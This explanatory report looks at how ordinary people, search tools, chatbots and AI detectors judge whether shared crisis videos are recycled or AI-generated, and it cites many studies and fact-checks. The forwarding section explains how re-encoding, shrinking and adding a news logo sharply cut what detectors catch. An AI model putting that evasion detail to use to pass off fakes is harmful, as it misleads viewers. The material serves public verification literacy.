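Advice about spotting flaws goes out of date because developers fix the flaws that people notice. People who learned to count fingers may take a hand with the right number of fingers as proof that a clip is real. Runway says that two years before its test, generators took several minutes to make choppy, pixelated clips a few seconds long. Liang and colleagues suggest using detectors to reward video generators during training for making clips that a detector can't recognise as AI-generated. The next model could then learn to avoid any flaw that software can reliably find.

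The RA-Bench results suggest that generators also differ in their mistakes, so a rule learned from one may not work on another. Many rules don't apply to the scene in question. Checking hands, for example, doesn't help with footage of a building collapsing in the distance, and participants in Runway's study did worse on architecture than on people.

Some supposed signs of AI are common in real footage. The questionnaire in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), a study of how people judge deepfakes, includes pixelation, glitches, low resolution and a shaky camera in its list of visual clues. A genuine phone video that has been forwarded a dozen times may have all of these. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues laid a faint, drifting copy of a genuine educational video over the original and found that viewers rated the altered version as less credible.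 People who treat poor quality as a warning sign will therefore distrust some real recordings and can miss AI-generated clips that look sharp.

Giving people a list of flaws to look for doesn't reliably help them spot deepfakes. In an online experiment with 454 people, those who received advice on visual clues did no better than those who didn't. Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025) note in *Spotting fakes* that improving people's detection has proved difficult.

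### What the tests leave out

Participants in these experiments know that some of the clips may be fake, because the researchers ask about it after each one. People scrolling through a family chat get no such prompt. In the eye-tracking results, people who were just following the story tended to miss the flaws, so detection rates may be lower in ordinary life than in the laboratory. But unprompted viewers may also mistake real clips for fakes less often, because they are not expecting fakes.

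Most of the tests also remove the sound. Xue and colleagues did so partly because the sound in their AI-generated clips often didn't match the picture, which would have made many of them easy to identify. Cooke and colleagues tested the same 30 videos with and without sound, and accuracy was 55.9% with it and 50.7% without. Sound helped slightly less when people didn't speak the language used in the video. It probably helped more with older generators than it does with current ones, which produce sound and picture together.

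Viewers in the laboratory also see no caption, comments or sender, and they can't search for the clip. Cooke and colleagues removed these to test perception alone. In a chat, a caption can make a fake more persuasive, but it can also supply a place and date to check. Someone who sees nothing wrong with an earthquake video can still check whether the earthquake happened. Scores from silent, uncaptioned clips measure only how well people can judge a video by eye.

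None of these tests measures how well people recognise recycled footage. Such a test would need to show people genuine clips with true and false captions and ask whether the footage matched the claim. Weikmann and colleagues' experiment with the von der Leyen interview came close, but participants rated the credibility of a post and did not try to identify where or when the video came from.

Recognising recycled footage also takes different skills from detecting AI-generated video. A viewer might recognise recycled footage from a road sign, a uniform, the weather or a memory of having seen the clip before, but these clues do not help in judging whether skin texture or moving water is AI-generated. In the imagined war-news group, about 40 of the year's false videos would be AI-generated and at least 140 would be real footage out of context. A member who could identify every AI-generated video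 would catch the 40, but that skill alone would not help them recognise that the real footage was out of context.

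## Tracing an old clip to its source

Recycled footage has usually been online before, often with its real date and place, so someone who can't judge a clip by eye can look for an earlier copy. Fact-checkers take one or more stills from the video, run a reverse image search on each and look for the oldest copy. They then compare the landmarks, signs, weather and sound in the video with the place and date in the caption.

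### What an older copy proves

A clip that was online on 31 May can't show something that happened the following November. One copy older than the claimed event is therefore enough to disprove a caption, even if nobody finds out where the footage came from. But if the oldest copy found dates from the day of the event, the video may be new, or the search may have missed an older one.

A recycled video may predate the event it is said to show by years or only days. Soon after the 2026 war with Iran began, an X user posted a video of a large explosion as footage of the war. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, matched it to a BBC video of a chemical warehouse blast in Tianjin, China, from August 2015. During the shorter war the previous June, another post claimed to show Americans protesting against US air strikes on Iran. Tuquero (2025), in *False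 war imagery flooded social media after US attack on Iran*, found that the video had been online since 14 June, the day of the nationwide "No Kings" protests and a week before the strikes. The video did show real protesters in the United States, so only its date revealed that the caption was false.

An earlier publication date can expose a false caption even when the clip shows the right city. In *Old videos and AI fakes cloud Middle East conflict*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, Summers (2026) examined a video that an Australian-based commentator had posted as a new wave of Iranian missiles hitting Tel Aviv. The video did show Iranian missiles over Tel Aviv, but a Portuguese radio network had published it on YouTube in June 2025. Comparing the skyline with photographs of Tel Aviv would have made the false caption more convincing.

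As with the wedding balcony clip, finding an older copy can also show that a video is computer-generated. Tuquero traced a video of lightning striking a plume of smoke, supposedly proof of a nuclear explosion in Iran, to a YouTube channel that had posted it four days earlier with the caption "ai video". The watermark on a clip of a B-2 bomber taking off led to a TikTok account that had tagged the clip as Microsoft Flight Simulator.

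Even if the older post has no label, the account's other posts may show that the video is fake. Summers found a video of an American boy crying over his father's coffin on a Facebook page with at least 18 similar scenes of children weeping for dead soldiers. In several, the mothers spoke exactly the same words.

### How the search matches pictures

Reverse image search works on still images. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, and nearly all of them look the same as the frames next to them, so verification tools extract only a few, called keyframes, to represent the different shots. A user can do the same by pausing the video and taking one screenshot per shot. A sharp frame that shows a building or a sign is more useful for the search than a frame full of smoke.

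The search engine turns each picture into numbers and compares them. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than its right-hand neighbour. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows produce a fingerprint of 64 ones and zeros. A compressed copy has much the same light and dark areas as the original, so their fingerprints might match in 60 places. The fingerprints of two unrelated pictures match in about 32 places by chance.

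Modern search engines generally use a richer description. A neural network converts the picture into a feature vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and its training gives similar-looking pictures similar lists. A common measure of how alike two vectors a and b are is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The engine keeps an index of vectors for the pictures it has already collected, finds the ones closest to the new picture's vector and ranks them. The companies don't publish their full ranking methods, which may also depend on the pages where the pictures appear.

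None of this shows whether the caption is true. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Verification to Amplification* that two pictures can look alike but be unrelated. Google separates the results into "Visual Matches", which look similar, and "Exact Matches", which are identical or nearly identical. A person tracing recycled footage mostly needs the exact matches.

### Checking the place and the time

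If the search finds no older copy, details in the video may still show that its caption is wrong. Geolocation means comparing a picture with maps, satellite images and other photographs to work out where it was taken. Tuquero recommends looking up any shop or street signs on Google Maps. PolitiFact, the site Tuquero writes for, compared the flight-deck markings in the video of the supposedly sunken Abraham Lincoln with photographs of the real carrier and found that they didn't match.

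Nearby places are harder to tell apart. The same commentator posted footage of burning cars as "Tel Aviv right now", but Summers found it in a Sky News report of 9 October 2023 about a rocket attack on Ashdod, another Israeli city about 30 kilometres away. Hebrew signs or Israeli number plates would not have distinguished the two, since both cities have them.

Shadows can help date a daytime clip. At noon, the sun's height above the horizon is 90 degrees minus the latitude, plus the sun's declination, which varies with the season. RAF Lakenheath, an air base in Suffolk, eastern England, is at a latitude of 52.4 degrees. On 13 November the declination is about −18 degrees, so the sun climbs no higher than about 20 degrees, and a person 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow at least five metres long on level ground. On 31 May the same person's noon shadow is about one metre long. A daytime video with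 short shadows therefore can't have been filmed at Lakenheath in November.

Other clues include leaves on the trees, winter coats, and rain on a day when weather records show none. A language or a type of siren can suggest a country, though the Algerian chant on the World Cup video showed how easily people can replace a soundtrack. Tuquero also suggests checking whether a supposedly huge event with many witnesses appears in only one video from one angle. That test is better at exposing an invented event than recycled footage, because many people will have filmed a real earthquake, and an old clip can circulate alongside their videos.

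### The red lights near Lakenheath

On the evening of 13 November 2026, US Air Force security forces responded to suspected drones over RAF Lakenheath, where the Air Force bases fighter jets (Altman, 2026, *Suspected Drones Over RAF Lakenheath Just Triggered Security Response*). The Air Force said no people, aircraft or buildings were affected. People on social media shared a video of fast-moving red lights in the sky as footage of the incident.

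A group member who searched the web for "Lakenheath drones" would have found Altman's report, which included official confirmation that something had happened. As with the treadmill clip, this confirmation was not evidence that the video showed the event.

Looking more closely at the lights wouldn't have helped much either. Footage of red lights in a dark sky has no street signs or shadows to check, and such lights are hard to identify even in person. The Aviationist's *UK Police Helicopter Reports Near Miss with U.S. F-15 from RAF Lakenheath* (2025) reported that during an earlier drone scare near the same base, a police helicopter crew mistook the flashing red lights of an American F-15 fighter for a drone.

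Full Fact's *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026), published on 18 November, rated the claim false because the video had been online since at least 31 May, 166 days before the incident. The verdict doesn't depend on who filmed the lights or what they were, and it would hold even if someone had filmed them over Lakenheath on an earlier night.

The video would have been much harder to check if someone had filmed it on 12 November over a different town. An older copy might have been online for only a few hours, and the footage might have shown no landmark to identify the place.

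### Where the search fails

#### Edited pictures

Small changes to a video can hide it from the simplest kind of search. Mirroring the picture swaps every pair of neighbouring squares, so each digit in the 64-digit fingerprint flips and the order in each row reverses. Cropping moves what remains to a different place on the grid, and a text banner covers part of the picture. Searches that use feature vectors handle all three changes better, but an edited copy can still rank below unrelated pictures. It helps to crop out captions, logos and the app's borders before searching, and to flip the still and search again if any writing in it reads backwards.

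#### Copies the search engine has never seen

A search engine can find only what it has indexed. That excludes WhatsApp chats and closed Facebook groups, and search engines cover some platforms much less thoroughly than others. They also often index a video's thumbnail and not every frame, so a still from the middle may match nothing even when the whole video is public. The opening frame and the most striking one are worth trying, since uploaders and platforms tend to choose these as thumbnails.

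#### Copies that repeat the false caption

Lin and colleagues measured what a search returns when it finds matches. They collected 95 misleading images that 11 American fact-checking sites had debunked in late August 2024. Automated computers in three parts of the United States searched Google for each image seven times over the next 15 days, producing 34,486 results. The researchers coded whether each page repeated the false claim, debunked it or was irrelevant.

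On the Exact Matches pages, 37.2% of results repeated the falsehood, 27.7% debunked it and 32.1% were irrelevant. In the top position, debunking results were more common than those repeating the falsehood (41.7% against 37.1%), but from the second result down, a user was more likely to see the false claim than a correction. On the Visual Matches pages, 78.9% of results were irrelevant and only 7.7% debunked the claim.

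A group member would probably get worse results than the researchers did. The researchers began searching the day after a fact-check came out, so every image already had at least one correction online. On the day of an earthquake, there may be no corrections yet. They also excluded low-resolution images such as video screenshots, which most people checking a clip from a chat would be using.

The audit may be too harsh in one respect, though. The coders counted a page as relevant only if it carried the image and dealt with the same issue as the fact-check. A 2023 news report showing the picture in its original setting would seem to fail that test, although someone tracing old footage needs exactly that kind of page. This could partly explain why out-of-context images scored worse than AI-generated ones. On a scale from −10 (every result repeats the falsehood) to +10 (every result debunks it),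 the Exact Matches pages averaged −1.78 for out-of-context images and +2.17 for AI-generated ones. After the researchers allowed for topic and timing, that particular gap could also be due to chance.

The number of posts that repeat a caption therefore doesn't show whether the caption is true. If a clip was already posted in 2023, it can't be footage of Tel Aviv this week, even if thirty posts caption it that way.

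#### Generic scenes

Some pictures contain too little detail to trace. In a user study for *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking of Out-of-Context Images via Online Resources* (2021), people judged whether images matched their captions using evidence gathered through online searches. Participants most often found the images in this evidence helpful (64%), but 12.3% of the examples were still hard to verify. Some paired a generic scene with a caption about a specific event, and for others the search had failed to find the image. A picture of a night sky, a flooded road or a crowd seen from behind often causes both problems.

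#### No match at all

An empty search result is weak evidence that a clip is new or that AI made it, though people easily read it as proof. Suppose a chat receives 100 clips, of which 60 are new and genuine, 30 are recycled and 10 are newly made with AI. A search finds older copies of 18 of the recycled clips and of nothing else. Of the 82 clips without a match, 12 are recycled and 10 are AI-generated. The share of recycled clips has halved, from 30% to about 15%, but the AI share has risen only from 10% to about 12%.

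The 18 is invented, because nobody has a good figure for how often these searches succeed. You can't get one from published fact-checks. Dufour and colleagues found that fact-checkers almost never mentioned a reverse image search unless it had worked, which makes the method look more reliable than it is.

### Searching from a phone

Most group members receive clips on a phone, where searching is more awkward. The quickest way to search is to pause the video, take a screenshot, crop it and open it with Google Lens in the Google app. Google's *Learn more about an image* describes an "About this image" tab, available in some regions, that appears when users swipe up through the results. The tab can show when Google first saw a similar version of the picture and which pages used it much earlier than the rest. On phones with Circle to Search, users can reach the same tab without leaving the chat.

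The date in that tab is when Google came across the picture, so the video may be older. The date may also belong to a similar image, a particular risk with generic scenes such as red lights in the sky. Users should open the old page and check that it contains the same shot.

Other free tools may find copies that Google misses. GIJN's *Four Quick Ways to Verify Images on a Smartphone*, a guide from a network of investigative journalists, covers TinEye and Photo Sherlock. TinEye can sort results by age, so users don't have to scroll through recent reposts.

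In November 2024, WhatsApp was testing a "Search on web" option for images shared in the app, Android Authority (2024) reported. According to WABetaInfo, the option was in the three-dot menu above an open image on Android and behind the share button on the iPhone. Those were test versions, so a group member may not have it. It searches with images, so users have to take a screenshot of a video first. The chat is encrypted, but using the option uploads the picture to Google, which people may not want to do with a photograph of someone's injured relative.

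An older WhatsApp feature puts a magnifying glass beside messages that people have forwarded many times. 9to5Google reported that it launched in Brazil, Italy, Ireland, Mexico, Spain, the UK and the US in August 2020. It works better for a chain message with a distinctive sentence than for a video sent without text, because it relies on a text search.

InVID-WeVerify, a free desktop browser extension made for journalists, extracts the keyframes from a video link or file and lets the user send each one to several search engines. It can save a lot of time on a compilation of clips from different disasters, but it can't find a copy that those search engines haven't indexed.

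### What happens when ordinary people search

Searching online to check a false story can make people more likely to believe it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles, some of them false. The researchers encouraged or required some participants to search online before answering. The articles were text, so the results apply only indirectly to video.

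In the first experiment, encouraging people to search raised the share of false articles they rated true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30%. In the second, people judged an article, searched and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% switched to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it switched to "false". The effect was about as large when other participants judged the same articles three to six months later, after fact-checks had had time to appear.

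The fifth experiment recorded what people typed and what Google returned. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points, and the increase was concentrated among people whose results included unreliable sites. When people pasted in the false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches with that phrase often led to unreliable sites, but no search that mentioned famine without "engineered" did. Researchers call a search term for which few reliable pages exist a data void.

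Searching also increased belief in true articles, by 15 points in the fifth experiment. It tended to make people more trusting of both true and false stories, rather than simply making them worse judges.

The caption on a clip shared in a chat works like a headline, and searching for its exact words will mostly turn up other posts with the same words. A reverse image search avoids this problem, though Lin and colleagues' results suggest that many of the matching pages will carry the caption anyway. A text search using neutral terms, such as the name of the town and the date, is a better way to find out whether the event happened.

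People who already doubt a video may do better when they search online. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online, and their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They seem to have had little faith in the videos before searching, whereas Aslett and colleagues found that many people changed their minds in the wrong direction.

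#### A trial of reverse image search

*Closing the Motivation Gap* (Qian, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested reverse image search on 1,419 Americans. Most saw an infographic explaining the method. Participants then rated the accuracy of four news posts on an imitation of Facebook. All four posts had genuine photographs, but two had false captions, and participants could right-click any picture to search for it. Some earned a dollar or a badge for each search, others earned one for each correct answer, and the rest earned nothing.

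The researchers scored how much more accurate people found the true posts than the misleading ones, on a scale from −4 to 4. Participants who had seen the infographic but got no reward averaged −0.04, so they couldn't tell the two apart. The best group, which earned a dollar per search, averaged only 0.25. That group also reported the strongest intention to use the tool again, at 4.34 out of 5 compared with 3.94 for the unrewarded group, but the trial didn't measure whether people later used it.

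A week later, the people who had earned rewards for correct answers scored highest, at about 0.94. Qian and colleagues see this as a sign of lasting skill. But four of the six posts in the second round were repeats, and these participants had already learned from their rewards which answers were right, so some may have remembered them.

The trial was also easier than real life. Participants had to use a computer because the researchers considered the search much harder on a phone. People who take paid online surveys also tend to be more comfortable with technology than the general public. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) points out that reverse image search takes time and mental effort, and that people have to repeat it for every suspicious picture. A group member who receives ten war clips in an evening is unlikely to trace them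 all, but could reasonably search for just the one they are about to forward.

### Asking a chatbot where a clip comes from

Many people now ask a chatbot when and where a clip was filmed instead of searching for the original. Chatbots can get this wrong even when the picture is genuine. In August 2025, users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, about a photograph of a starving girl that an AFP photographer had just taken in Gaza. Grok answered that it was from Yemen in 2018. AFP reported that Grok acknowledged the error when challenged, then repeated the claim the next day.

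Breaking news is a particularly bad time to ask a chatbot about a picture. A picture taken this morning can't have been in the model's training data, and the model may match the scene to a famous older one that looks similar. If it searches the web, it finds the same reposts and false captions as everyone else. Today's models are better than those of 2025, but they still can't find an original that nobody has indexed. Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst in Israel who collects war misinformation, told Tuquero that a chatbot's accuracy also depends on how the user phrases the question. "Is this Tel Aviv today?" is a more leading question than "Where is this?"

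Researchers are building systems for this job. *"Image, Tell me your story!"* (2024) tries to recover a picture's original context from web evidence, whereas most earlier systems only scored whether the picture was misleading. Another system, Sniffer, checks whether an image fits its caption, gathers outside evidence and explains its verdict. Developers have mostly tested such tools on datasets, and *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) notes that earlier work hadn't established whether they help people.

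Hagin advises checking the sources a chatbot provides and never relying on its summary alone. For a suspected recycled clip, that means asking the chatbot for the oldest page that contains the same footage, opening the page and comparing the shots. If the chatbot gives a date but no page, the date is only a guess, which the group member can test with a reverse image search before posting it in the group chat.

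## What AI detectors and chatbots can tell a user

If a search finds no older copy of a clip, a group member may use software to check whether AI made it. Free detectors and general chatbots will both give an answer, but most detectors that researchers have tested do little better than guessing on recent AI-generated clips. They do worse once a clip has been copied and shrunk on its way to a chat. Most of this evidence concerns AI-generated clips, not recycled footage.

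### How a detector arrives at a score

Developers train a detector on a large collection of labelled real and AI-generated material, adjusting the program until its output separates the two groups. Hive, which makes one of the detectors that Lead Stories uses, reports training its model on millions of examples. The program picks up whatever patterns distinguish the groups in its training data, without being given a list of flaws to look for. These include patterns that people can't see and some that have nothing to do with AI.

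Some detectors examine single frames. AI generators build images differently from cameras, which can leave a slightly wrong balance of coarse and fine detail or a texture that is too regular. Nvidia's video detector measures statistical traces of this kind and scores both each frame and the whole video, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026). Frame-based tools usually average their scores over a sample of frames, so a flaw that lasts a fraction of a second may hardly affect the result. Temporal detectors instead compare frames in sequence and can pick up flicker or a surface pattern that drifts while the object stays still.

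An AI detector outputs a number, often shown as a percentage, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a clip counts as AI-generated. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more fakes but also flags more real clips, as a suspicious viewer would.

### AUC and the 5% test

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI-generated clip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half:

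AUC = P(AI clip scores higher) + ½ × P(scores are equal)

Suppose three AI-generated clips score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two real clips score 0.5 and 0.2. Matching each AI-generated clip with each real one makes six pairs, and the AI-generated clip has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 83%. Random scores give 50%. An AUC below 50% means that the detector tends to give real clips higher scores than AI-generated ones.

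AUC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a user sees the verdict at only one. Researchers therefore also measure the share of AI-generated clips a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of real clips. A detector that gave random scores would catch 5% of the AI-generated clips.

The two measures can give very different results. Liang and colleagues ran a detector called ReStraV on clips from the generator Kling. Its AUC was 67.4%, compared with 50% for chance, yet at a 5% false-alarm rate it caught none of the Kling clips. The detector scored the Kling clips as more artificial than the typical real clip, but it gave some real clips even higher scores.

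### Detectors on crisis footage

Liang and colleagues tested three kinds of software on RA-Bench, their collection of real crisis clips and AI-generated versions that start from the same first frame. The first kind was traditional detectors, which only produce a score. The seven they tested had AUCs between 67.6% and 98.6% on public tests of other material, but their average AUC on RA-Bench ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on the generator. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the AI-generated clips on average, close to the 5% expected from random scoring.

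The earlier tests didn't show which detector to trust, either. Of six detectors with results on the same public test, the one that ranked second there came last on RA-Bench, and the one that ranked last came third. The best detector also changed from one generator to another, so a group member who doesn't know which generator made a clip, if any did, would have trouble choosing a detector.

The students who judged RA-Bench by eye did better than this. Their d′ of 1.01 corresponds to an AUC of about 76% if the scores follow the bell curves that signal detection theory assumes. The conversion is AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

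#### A model that learned the length of a clip

The second kind was multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, that developers had trained further to spot AI-generated video. Two versions of one called Skyra seemed the most successful, with balanced accuracy of 68.5% and 69.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI-generated clips and the share of real clips that a model identifies correctly.

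Much of that success came from timing. Liang and colleagues remade the clips from one generator, Wan 2.2, with the same first frames and prompts, but made them all about five seconds long. One version of Skyra had caught 33.8% of the original clips, and it caught 96.4% of the five-second ones. Skyra normally receives each frame with its timestamp. When the researchers replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, balanced accuracy fell to 54–55%. In the public data they checked, clips that ended at exactly five seconds tended to carry one label, so Skyra had probably learned to treat a clip's length as a sign of AI.

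Another specially trained model, BusterX++, caught between 4% and 9% of the AI-generated clips, depending on the generator, because it called almost everything real.

The specially trained models also did worse when the generator was given more real material. They caught 70.5% of the clips Wan 2.2 made from a written prompt alone, 42.7% when it also had a real first frame, and 28.3% when it had real first and last frames. A fake disaster video that begins with a photograph of a real street is therefore harder for these models to catch. The traditional detectors did not decline steadily in this way, but they were close to chance or below it in all three cases.

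#### Clips that had already fooled people

The third kind was general-purpose models without special training, like those that power chatbots. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of these, with a balanced accuracy of 63.4% when it had to give a simple verdict. Its balanced accuracy fell to 54.7% on a set that paired the 633 AI-generated clips that five reviewers had all called real with their real counterparts. In that set, it caught about a third of the AI-generated clips and accepted about three-quarters of the real ones as real.

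The seven traditional detectors averaged an AUC of 47.5% on the same clips. A group member is most likely to want a second opinion on a clip that looks real, and software helped least with those clips.

### Speakers and home videos

Crisis scenes may be unusually hard for detectors, since smoke and water offer few clues. But detectors have also struggled with videos of one person talking. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of people speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, and made 2,420 AI-generated ones with seven generators. They tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. The best reached an AUC of 69.7%, down from 89.9% on a benchmark of face swaps and animated faces. Another fell from 94.3% to 49.8%.

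An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, correctly identified 52.6% of the AI-generated clips and 76.0% of the real ones. By the same conversion as before, that is an AUC of about 71%, so people did about as well as the best detector.

People and detectors did well on different clips. People labeled as fake 25.2% of the clips from one image-to-video generator, LTX 2.3, and 24.0% of the real clips. They probably saw no useful clue in the LTX clips. The best detector had an AUC of 81.5% on those clips, so software can evidently find traces that people miss, at least for some generators.

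Detectors struggle largely because their training data is old. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from a single recent generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and its AUC rose to at least 93% on three commercial generators it hadn't been trained on. On a fourth, Kling 3.0, it stayed at about 70%. Retraining on LTX 2.3 instead made the detector slightly worse on average. Developers can therefore make a detector much better by retraining it on new generators, but they can't know in advance which other new generators it will work on.

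Detector performance also depends on what the clip shows. *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) found that detectors with AUCs above 90% on general scenes scored only about 50% on face manipulations.

#### Footage filmed at home

Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested 95 detectors on videos that resemble what people film themselves. Volunteers recorded everyday actions at home, such as drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the researchers used free software to swap the faces in copies. On these videos, 100 people averaged 78.4% accuracy and the detectors 53.7%. On better-quality YouTube videos, another 100 people averaged 74.3% and the detectors 61.0%.

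People and detectors also made opposite mistakes. When several people's combined ratings were confidently wrong, they had usually accepted a fake. The detectors' combined ratings were confidently wrong on only eight of 2,000 videos, all of them real videos flagged as fake. Postiglione and colleagues suspect that the detectors mistook ordinary compression for a sign of manipulation.

Combining people's ratings raised accuracy on the home videos to 92.8%, while combining the detectors' scores reached only 60.7%. People in a group chat could not reproduce this method exactly, because the researchers gave more weight to participants who had been right about other videos. The fakes were face swaps, in which the room and the body are real, so the result may not apply to scenes generated entirely by AI.

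### What forwarding does to a detector

By the time a clip reaches a chat, it has usually lost some of the detail that detectors search for traces of AI generation. Liang and colleagues simulated this with 150 real clips and 1,350 AI-generated versions of them. They re-encoded each clip twice, using two common compression methods, which is roughly what happens when several platforms process an upload in turn. They then made one further change at a time, either halving the width and height, cutting the frame rate to eight frames a second, or adding a made-up news badge in the upper right corner. Finally, they applied all the changes together.

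The table gives the average for the five set-ups of the specially trained models (two versions of Skyra, each with and without frame times, and BusterX++).

| What happened to the clip | AI clips caught | Real clips accepted as real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.0% | 73% |
| Re-encoding | 29.9% | 79% |
| Re-encoding and halved size | 7.9% | 85% |
| Re-encoding and 8 frames a second | 19.8% | 77% |
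| Re-encoding and a news badge | 14.0% | 88% |
| All four | 1.4% | 93% |

Halving the size did the most damage of the three additions, perhaps because it averages neighbouring pixels, which removes fine texture. The lower frame rate mostly hurt the versions of Skyra that relied on frame times.

Adding a news logo about a tenth of the picture's width more than halved the share of AI-generated clips that were caught, even though the logo changes nothing in the scene. This may be because videos with news logos were mostly real in the training data. Anyone can add a logo to a fake, and people who pass clips off as news have an obvious reason to.

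With all four changes, the models labeled about 7% of the real clips as AI-generated but only 1.4% of the AI-generated ones. An "AI" verdict under those conditions is, if anything, slight evidence that a clip is real.

Eight frames a second is far below the usual 24 to 30, so the full combination is harsher than most forwarded clips go through. But re-encoding and shrinking are common, and together they reduced detection to fewer than one in twelve AI-generated clips.

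The traditional detectors were already close to chance on the untouched clips, with an average AUC of 51.4%, which fell to 47.3% on the altered ones. ForgeLens dropped from the best of the seven, at 61.6%, to the worst, at 35.6%. Nvidia says the signals its detector checks survive compression and re-encoding, but the EBU had mixed results with the demo.

### What a flag is worth

As with human judges, the value of an "AI" verdict depends on how common AI-generated clips are. Suppose again that a group member checks 1,000 clips, of which 100 are AI-generated. On the untouched clips in the forwarding test, the seven traditional detectors caught an average of 5.7% of the AI-generated ones at a 5% false-alarm rate. Such a detector would flag about 6 of the 100 fakes and 45 of the 900 real clips. Only about 11% of its flags would be right, barely better than the 10% expected from flagging clips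 at random.

The clips it didn't flag would be no safer. They would number about 949, and 94 of them would be AI-generated, which is 9.9%.

In a chat where 10% of the clips are AI-generated, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would have to catch more than 45% of them for most of its flags to be right. The highest catch rate among the seven detectors on any RA-Bench generator was 25.2%. In the forwarding test, ForgeLens caught 17.3% of the untouched AI-generated clips, so 28% of its flags in this chat would be right. After all four changes, it caught 3.0%, and a clip it flagged would be less likely to be AI-generated than one picked at random.

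### "97.2% likely AI"

Fact-checkers use detectors and sometimes publish the score. After floods hit Nepal and Tibet on 26 August 2026, a post on X presented a video of water destroying a village street as footage of the disaster. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Claiming To Show Nepal Flooding Is AI-Generated* (2026) reported that Hive's detector rated the video 97.2% likely to be AI-generated.

The chance that a clip with this score is AI-generated depends on which clips people submit, so the natural reading, a 2.8% chance that the video was real, is not always correct. Suppose the score is exactly right for a collection in which half the clips are AI-generated, meaning that 97.2% of the clips that get it are AI-generated. The score is then about 35 times as common among AI-generated clips as among real ones (97.2 divided by 2.8). In a chat where 10% of clips are AI-generated, a clip with the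 same score would have a 79% chance of being AI-generated. The chance would be 59% in the war-news group, where 4% of clips are AI-generated, and only 12% in the quiet family chat, where 0.4% are.

These figures apply only if the score is accurate, and detectors' confidence is a poor indicator of accuracy. In the study of home videos, the detectors' average confidence was 82% when they were right and 80% when they were wrong, compared with 90% and 77% for people.

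Hive's detector has also given a real video almost the same score as the fake one, with a difference of 0.3 points. When Netanyahu answered the March rumours of his death with a video of himself in a café, people shared a Hive result rating it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, a NewsGuard test by Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), suggests that a filter or light edit had blurred the background and misled the detector. But Hive found no sign of AI in the treadmill clip, which was AI-generated.

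This is why fact-checkers look for evidence that doesn't depend on the score. Lead Stories pointed out that red boxes appear from nowhere in the Nepal video and that the motorcycles are too large. As the view moves from right to left, a different building and tree replace the ones that were there a moment before. No camera could have recorded that change, and readers can check it by watching the clip.

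PolitiFact (2026) compared the beams and shelves behind Netanyahu in the café video with those in a video that designers had posted from the same café in September 2025, and they matched. The café had also posted other pictures of the visit. GetReal Security, a specialist company, analysed the sound and picture and found no sign of AI.

### Tools that are open to the public

The research tests above did not include Hive or other commercial services, which may be better than the detectors academics can download. Independent tests of commercial services are smaller and mostly cover still images.

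In early 2026, Stuart Thompson ran more than 1,000 scans through over a dozen detectors and chatbots for the New York Times article *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* Only a few could analyse video, and their results were mixed. They did well on real footage, such as iPhone recordings and news clips. Thompson concluded that the tools can support a suspicion but can't confirm it.

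Blachez and colleagues tested five tools on 15 genuine news photographs from the Iran war and on two edited versions of each. They counted any score of 50% or more as an "AI" verdict.

- Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes on the 15 genuine photographs, AI or Not wrongly flagged one, ZeroGPT three and ScamAI six.
- When the researchers had used AI to change what a photograph showed, for example by adding a missile strike, AI or Not caught all 15. Sightengine caught five, and Hive missed at least four.
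- When they had used AI only to improve the lighting and blur the background, the tools flagged between 27% and 93% of the pictures.

The tools that never wrongly flagged a real photograph were the ones that missed the most serious edits, as would happen if the tools used different thresholds. A perfect score on 15 real photographs is also weak evidence, because a tool that wrongly flags one in six would still make no mistakes on 15 about 6% of the time.

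Using several tools doesn't necessarily help. The five tools gave conflicting results on 35 of the 45 images. Someone who already believes a clip is fake can easily keep trying tools until one labels it fake.

#### Cost, language and upload limits

Users can check a video for free with Hive's extension for the Chrome browser, which also checks images, audio and text and guesses which generator made a clip. It needs no account, though companies that want to check large numbers of files have to go through Hive's sales team. The store listing gives English as the only language. People who don't know English would have less trouble reading a percentage than understanding what it means. The extension was last updated in January 2025, but Hive promises in the listing to update the model behind it regularly, so that date may not show how current the detector is.

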